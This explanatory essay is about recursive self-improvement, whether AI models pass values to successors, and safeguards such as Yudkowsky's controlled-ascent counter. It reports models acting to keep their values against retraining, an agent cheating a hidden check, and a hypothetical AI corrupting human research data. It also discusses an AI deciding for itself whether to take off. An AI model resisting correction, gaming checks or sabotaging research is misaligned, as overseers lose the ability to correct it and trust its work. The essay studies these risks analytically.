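Much of what a successor learns may come from text that an older model wrote. A 2025 study by Cloud and colleagues found that such text can carry a trait that no reader would notice, an effect known as subliminal learning. In an experiment described in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026), researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats and ask it to continue lists of random numbers. They discard anything that isn't a three-digit number or a separator, then train a "student" model on the rest. When they ask the student for its favourite animal, it sometimes says cats.

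If a preference for cats can pass from one model to another through a list of numbers, perhaps a more dangerous trait could too, and filtering out bad content would not stop it. But Nief and colleagues found that the effect is fragile. In the open-weight models they studied, it depended on LoRA, a method that saves compute by training a small add-on and leaving the original weights unchanged. The effect disappeared when training changed all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt. One student model mentioned wolves in 97.9 per cent of its answers with the system prompt used in its training, but in only about 13 per cent with no system prompt. Before training, the figure was 8.9 per cent.

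This makes subliminal learning an unreliable way for an AI to pass its values to a successor that a laboratory trains in full. The question remains open, because Cloud and colleagues found the effect most reliably in OpenAI's models, and OpenAI has not published how its training service works. The experiments test transmission over only one generation and involve no self-improvement.

A parent can also teach its child openly. Hintze had Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, generate training text for a child that had the same design but started with random weights. After training on about two billion words and word fragments, the child had recovered only about a third of its parent's advantage over guessing on standard tests. It was more likely to retain the facts on which its parent's confidence was highest. But it almost perfectly copied the program for making its own offspring, because Hintze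 had repeatedly trained it on that program throughout.

If values are passed on in the same way, a successor might learn its predecessor's everyday politeness but lose its judgement about rare emergencies, which seldom appear in the predecessor's writing. Developers could prevent some of this by training the successor on such cases, but they would have to know which ones mattered. The comparison is also imperfect, because in a takeoff the successor would know more than its predecessor, not less.

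### One bad model and its descendants

The experiments so far did not require a model to care what its successor is like. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) considers models that do care, and reports that when models think of themselves as existing in several copies or versions, they accept being replaced by another "self" and prefer to replicate themselves. Such a model might regard its successor as another self and try to pass on its own character, even if its developers had asked for something else. Other experiments have found that some models act to keep their values when they expect training to change them.

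This is active preservation, and like Gandhi's refusal of the pill, it protects bad values as well as good ones. These experiments are closer to a takeoff in one respect, since laboratories already use models to generate training data and evaluate new versions. But a model that shows a preference in a test scenario may not be able to carry out the plan unnoticed.

Ord warns that recursive self-improvement could let a single unaligned AI deliberately corrupt all the AIs that come after it. Suppose each new model has a 5 per cent chance of turning out bad on its own. If people build every model independently, the tenth still has a 5 per cent chance of being bad. If each model shapes the next and a bad one always corrupts its successor, the chance that the tenth is bad rises to 40 per cent. These figures are illustrative, but they show why it matters to keep some part of each model's training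 beyond its predecessor's control.

### Whether AI can check its own successors

AI could also make bad successors easier to catch. In *Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks*, Jeff Clune argues that self-improving methods can automatically search for a model's surprising abilities and failures, and then help repair them. Clune is a computer scientist who has studied such methods for years and also worked on the Darwin Gödel Machine. He is not neutral, because he co-founded Recursive Superintelligence, a company that works on self-improving AI, but he takes the risks seriously and believes somebody will build the technology anyway.

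Some of the experiments support him. Shao and colleagues gave agents popular programs from the internet in which they had hidden malicious code. One model rejected only 7 per cent of the programs without special instructions, but 69 per cent when told to check for safety first. It could already recognise much of the danger but did not check for it unless told to. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the ancestors of the agent that scored 1.67 without cheating first improved their own records of tool use, which made the fault easier to detect.

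A checker that misses 31 per cent of malicious programs is still weak protection against repeated attacks. If its chances of catching each program were independent, it would catch ten out of ten only 2 per cent of the time. The agent that cheated is also a concern, because it defeated a check whose code it couldn't see. People could still find the trick by reading a few changed lines of its program, but they couldn't read a change to the weights in the same way.

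Automated checking also has to keep up with the AI systems it checks. Ord thinks recursive self-improvement would probably speed up the sources of risk more than the work that reduces risk. He adds that if each new model is a much bigger jump than the last, society loses the chance to learn from the mistakes of moderately powerful models. Clune's methods would help most if laboratories devoted a good part of their AI labour to them and waited for the results.

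Checkers can often read a model's reasoning as well as its answers, but this may become harder. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) finds that when models learn by trial and error on unfamiliar problems whose answers a computer can verify, their language drifts from ordinary usage. Two copies of the same model trained separately on the same task also become harder for each other to understand. The paper proves that developers cannot limit this drift without limiting the reward the model can earn, so a laboratory that wants readable reasoning may have to accept a less capable model.

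If the model checking a successor comes from the same line, it may have inherited the same fault, or may favor a successor that resembles it. An older model that people have studied longer, or one from another company, is less likely to share the fault but may also be less able to understand what it is checking.

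## Whether a benevolent AI would choose to take off

Even an AI that could reliably check its successors might decide not to build one. It might think that nobody should have the power a takeoff would give it, or it might not trust its own values enough to keep improving itself without help. In 2001 Yudkowsky wanted a Friendly AI to take both reasons seriously, though he expected it to reject the first. He proposed a way to make it act on the second.

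### The Transition Guide and the Sysop

Yudkowsky uses the term "Transition Guide" for a Friendly seed AI that has become superintelligent and helps humanity through the changes that follow. The AI would have to decide first whether to acquire this power and then how to use it. Yudkowsky allowed that "perhaps the Friendly decision is to never acquire that power", but he thought the AI should acquire it as fast as it could.

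Yudkowsky argued that holding power is different from abusing it. People are right to fear powerful people, because humans evolved a tendency to exploit power for their own benefit. An AI that did not evolve would lack this tendency unless somebody built it in. He also noted that people who want to advance a cause tend to collect power that would serve any other purpose equally well. John D. Rockefeller could have spent the money he gave to charity on anything else, whereas Gandhi's influence depended on people's respect for his peacefulness. A superintelligence would have power like Rockefeller's, so only its values would protect people.

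Yudkowsky guessed that the Transition Guide would become a "Sysop", an AI that manages all the matter in the solar system much as an operating system manages a computer. People could do whatever they liked with their share, but anyone who tried to turn it into a laser aimed at a neighbour's house would get an error message. He compared this with the future in Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora*, in which uploaded people live in many independent communities. He saw two dangers if each community had its own AI:

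- **An aggressor eventually appears.** Suppose each new AI has a 2 per cent chance of being one. The chance of at least one aggressor is about half after 35 AIs and 87 per cent after 100. If attack is easier than defence, it conquers everyone who lacks a superintelligence's protection.
- **Nobody can rescue the victims of a cruel community.** If defence is easier than attack, rulers who create and torture people are safe behind their defences.

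A Sysop could prevent both, but Yudkowsky didn't want programmers to build this outcome into the AI, because it was only his prediction of what a benevolent mind would choose. If the facts showed that no single entity could be trusted with so much power, a Friendly AI would favour many independent civilisations instead.

### Would a good mind want that much power?

Waser's rule that no self should want to be without peer would forbid an AI to become a Sysop. A strong desire for power is a warning sign in humans, but it is weak evidence about whether an AI is benevolent, because a Friendly AI and a paperclip maximiser would both have uses for power. Many people would nonetheless go further than Waser and say that no benevolent mind could want to be a Sysop.

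Yudkowsky's answer deals with corruption but not with honest mistakes. An AI with slightly wrong values would do more harm as its power grew, even if power did not corrupt it. He also said that his verdict depended strictly on the premise that power corrupts only humans. That premise is less secure for large language models because, although they did not evolve, they learn from text full of people seizing power and making excuses for it.

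On the other hand, if a benevolent AI refuses to take off, the next AI able to do so may be less scrupulous, so refusing is also a decision on everyone's behalf. The AI could try to prevent dangerous takeoffs and leave everything else to people, but to stop every rival it would have to be stronger than all of them, which would require much of the power it had hoped to avoid.

### Controlled ascent

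An AI can take off once it has enough computing power and is good enough at rewriting its own code. Neither depends on how much its programmers have taught it about Friendliness, so it may be able to take off before they have finished teaching it. Yudkowsky therefore proposed controlled ascent, which he summarised as "slow down and ask for directions".

The simplest version is a counter that programmers could add to any self-improving program, even one as primitive as Eurisko. It records how many improvements, such as new rules or better settings, the program has made since the programmers last checked it and pressed a button to confirm that it still seemed all right. If the program normally makes about 1,000 improvements a day and the programmers check it every evening, the count never goes much above 1,000, and a two-week holiday brings it to only 14,000. A count of 50,000 probably means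 that something unusual is happening.

For an AI that can understand the reason for slowing down but does not yet know all its own code, Yudkowsky suggested three limits:

| Unvalidated improvements | What happens | Value the AI gives to further growth |
|---|---|---|
| Below 50,000 | The AI improves itself as usual | +1000 |
| 50,000 | It stops trying to improve and calls the programmers | −100 |
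| 51,000 | It saves its state and goes into stasis until they arrive | −10,000 |
| 51,050 | Separate emergency code shuts it down | – |

The gap of 1,000 allows for learning that continues automatically after the AI stops trying to improve. The last 50 give it a chance to shut itself down before the emergency code does.

The program has to check the count after every improvement, because a takeoff could be very fast. At one improvement a second, the AI would reach the first limit in about 14 hours and the second about 17 minutes later. At 1,000 a second, it would reach the first limit after 50 seconds and the other after 51.

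A primitive program will stop because its code makes it stop. A more mature AI might treat the counter as a fault and repair it, as it would any other imposed rule, so it needs a reason to stop that its own goals support. It wants to improve itself only to do more good, and it knows that it may have faults that its programmers could see but it can't. The more it changes without their guidance, the more likely further growth is to make it less Friendly, and eventually the risk outweighs the benefit.

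Yudkowsky gave the values in the table only as examples, but a simple calculation shows how self-doubt could produce them. Suppose further growth is worth +1,000 if it goes well and −1,000,000 if it makes the AI unFriendly. If the AI sees no risk, the expected value is +1,000. If it puts the risk at 0.11 per cent, the expected value falls to about −100, and at 1.1 per cent it falls to about −10,000, so an AI can have good reason to stop even when it is almost certain that it is still Friendly.

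The negative values apply only to additional growth, so the AI keeps the improvements it has already made. At −100 it can still do other useful work. If an urgent job is worth +500 and will teach it a new skill along the way, it should do the job at −100 but not at −10,000.

### Where controlled ascent falls short

Yudkowsky called the counter a makeshift safeguard and pointed out that it counts improvements without measuring their quality. A discovery that doubles the AI's intelligence adds one to the count, as does a slightly better setting. The AI might reach general intelligence within its first 50,000 improvements. Yudkowsky thought the counter would provide 90 per cent of the possible benefit for 10 per cent of the effort. This seems optimistic, since he expected a few deep insights to play a large part in a takeoff, and the counter would treat each of them like any minor improvement.

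The button has a similar weakness. If a programmer spent one minute on each of the 1,000 improvements made on a normal day, the review would take nearly 17 hours. In practice the programmers would be confirming a general impression of the AI, and they might miss a subtle change in its values.

Controlled ascent can also only postpone a takeoff. The AI waits because people may still find something wrong, and this reason disappears at the Bayesian Boundary, when they can no longer tell it anything new. Yudkowsky thought a permanent delay was probably impossible to justify to any AI with sound goals, as was a series of short delays if the AI concluded that its programmers had lost their nerve. He wanted the pause to be short compared with the project's lead, so that a less careful project could not overtake it.

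### Why even a selfish AI might hold back

Controlled ascent relies on the AI caring what its programmers think. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, the legal scholar Salib (2024) argues that an AI with no concern for people would also have reason to wait, because a more capable AI with different goals would be as dangerous to the AI that built it as to humans.

Salib illustrates this with an AI that gets rewards for making paperclips. During training it comes to value bending metal into paperclip shapes, because that is how it earns its rewards. It then builds a more capable successor and trains it with the same rewards. The successor discovers that casting paperclips is faster than bending them, and comes to value casting. The successor makes more paperclips, but to the first AI it is a disaster, because it takes metal that the first AI wanted to bend.

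Researchers have seen AI systems learn the wrong goal in this way. In an experiment that Salib describes, an AI earned rewards for opening chests with keys. Its training environments always had more chests than keys, so it learned to pick up every key. In an environment with twice as many keys as chests, it kept collecting keys it could not use.

The first AI in Salib's example can't simply copy its goals to the second, because it can't read them in its own weights. This worry applies to more AIs than the Löbian obstacle, which concerns only those that rely on proofs.

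Salib expects an AI to understand the danger before it can improve itself, and to be able to improve itself before it knows how to give a successor the right goals. Most people can follow the argument for AI risk, few can advance the state of the art in AI, and nobody has solved alignment. GPT-4 could already explain the danger, including the danger to AIs. He therefore predicts that AI progress will level off for a time at roughly human ability, at least if the choice is left to AIs. This would give people a chance to solve alignment before progress resumes.

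### How an AI might improve anyway

An AI has safer ways to improve than training a successor. It could get faster chips, add new tools, or make copies of itself that shut down after finishing a task. Salib replies that copies could become competitors if each copy's goal refers to itself, and that a mind running at a very different speed might develop different priorities. Both are possible, but an AI could limit these risks by making small changes and giving its copies little independence. Even modest gains might put it well above human ability.

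The AI could also modify itself gradually, test each change and go back to a saved version if something went wrong. Salib thinks this is no safer, because an AI that retrains itself has in effect become a successor, and if its goals have changed, it won't want to change them back. But the original could stay in control while it tested a modified copy. It would still have to judge the copy's goals, though comparing two nearly identical versions should be easier than judging an entirely new model.

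Rivals give an AI a different reason to build a successor. Suppose it thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the successor will abandon its goals, but a 60 per cent chance that, if it waits, its developers or a competitor will replace it with a model that has other goals. The AI can then fully accept Salib's argument and still choose to build the successor, because waiting puts its goals at greater risk.

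Salib answers that AIs might cooperate better than people do, because there may be only a few of them at first and they might be able to read one another's plans in their code. But he concedes that reading those plans would require them to understand the code, which is the problem that made them cautious in the first place. He also suggests that they might hold back human research by corrupting data or adding bugs. That might delay superintelligence, but people would already have lost control of the AIs doing it.

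Caution would also restrain some AIs more than others. An AI with a simple goal may find it relatively easy to confirm that its successor shares it, whereas one that cares about many aspects of human life has much more to check. An AI that doesn't mind if its values change wouldn't need to check at all. If all three existed, the one with the most humane values might wait while the others went ahead.

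Contrary to Salib, *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, from the online supplement to a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that AIs able to improve themselves probably will, though not necessarily in ways people would like. Its reason is that greater intelligence helps with almost any goal. Salib shows that this conclusion does not always follow, since an AI gains nothing from a more intelligent successor that works against it. But his argument gives AIs reason to hesitate only in some circumstances.

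Events since then have not followed his prediction. Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026) reports that Claude now leads 26 per cent of Anthropic's research on developing its models, under human supervision. Models that can explain Salib's argument are therefore helping to build their successors, although AI has not solved alignment. They may have no strong goals of their own to protect, or training may have taught them to do the work even if they do.

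### Whether compassion favours waiting or hurrying

About 60 million people die every year. If a benevolent superintelligence could prevent most of these deaths, each day of delay would lead to up to 160,000 preventable deaths. But if its values contained a serious mistake, a takeoff could kill everyone.

An AI could weigh the risk of taking off too early against the deaths it would fail to prevent by waiting. Suppose it estimates a 10 per cent chance that taking off now would end in human extinction, and each month of checking halves the remaining risk. The first month reduces the risk by 5 percentage points and the second by 2.5. About 0.06 per cent of the world's population dies of ordinary causes each month. Counting only people now alive, the AI should wait seven months, because the eighth would reduce the risk by only 0.04 points.

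Suppose there is also a 0.4 per cent chance each month that a rival will launch a catastrophic AI first. The AI should then wait only four months, and it would take off with a remaining risk of 0.6 per cent instead of 0.08 per cent. If the AI also counted future generations, it should wait longer, because extinction would prevent them from living. Yudkowsky gave a similar qualitative rule in 2001, saying that launching an imperfect AI made sense only if the extra risk from launching it now rather than later was small compared with the risk of some other catastrophe in the meantime.

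A benevolent AI would therefore have reason to pause, but it would have reason to pause indefinitely only if the risk stopped falling while still high. However, the AI has to estimate the risk itself. If its values are wrong, it may also misjudge how likely they are to be wrong, which is a good reason to let people check the estimate.

An empathetic AI might find it harder to wait, because the suffering of people who will die today is vivid, while the victims of a possible mistake are hypothetical. An AI moved mainly by the distress it perceives would tend to hurry, while one that felt much guiltier about harm it caused than about harm it failed to prevent might wait too long.

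If the AI respected people's choices as well as their welfare, it would also have reason to ask them before taking off. In 2001, Yudkowsky was reluctant to allow this because he feared that news of a takeoff could cause a worldwide panic. He wanted a project whose AI was taking off to call a single adviser at his institute, who should tell nobody else, including him. This secrecy is hard to reconcile with a standard of Friendliness that centres on people's own choices.

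### The same decision in human hands

In September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, left the industry and accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives", according to the Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. A few days later, on 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to slow development. He warned that swarms of AI agents could take over the internet in as little as six months (Berkowitz, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*). Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI quickly agreed. Within nine hours, the four biggest laboratories had endorsed a slower pace (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*).

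The Turing Award winner Geoffrey Hinton published a more detailed warning on 28 September with OpenAI's chief scientist, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, a co-founder of Anthropic and others. Their white paper, summarised by Olson (2026) in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"*, described a scenario in which a year's advances take weeks. They considered this far from certain, because limited computing power, diminishing returns or long training runs could prevent it. But if an explosion did begin, they wrote, "the window for action may close".

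Meanwhile the work continued. Anthropic published its 26 per cent figure within days of Amodei's appeal, and OpenAI announced an automated "research intern" the same month. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the non-profit Future of Life Institute, told Fortune that fully autonomous self-improvement was "probably the worst idea in the history of humanity". A month later, *A New Report Sheds Light on the Secretive Race* (Perrigo, 2026) described companies warning about self-improving AI while working to build it.

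The warnings may still have been sincere, because a company that slows down alone may lose its lead to a less careful one. A cautious AI with rivals faces the same problem. Martin writes in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* that competing incentives could make a slowdown unlikely. President Trump blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerating the dangers.

The white paper's proposals resemble controlled ascent, with outsiders in the programmers' role. Under them, governments could see how far AI research is automated, independent evaluators could examine it, and someone could pause it. A threshold that one company sets for itself, as Anthropic has, does not bind its competitors. A shared limit would also need a better measure than the percentage of research that AI leads. Like the 2001 counter, that percentage can rise because AI has taken over routine work, and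 it may hardly move when AI makes the most important discovery.
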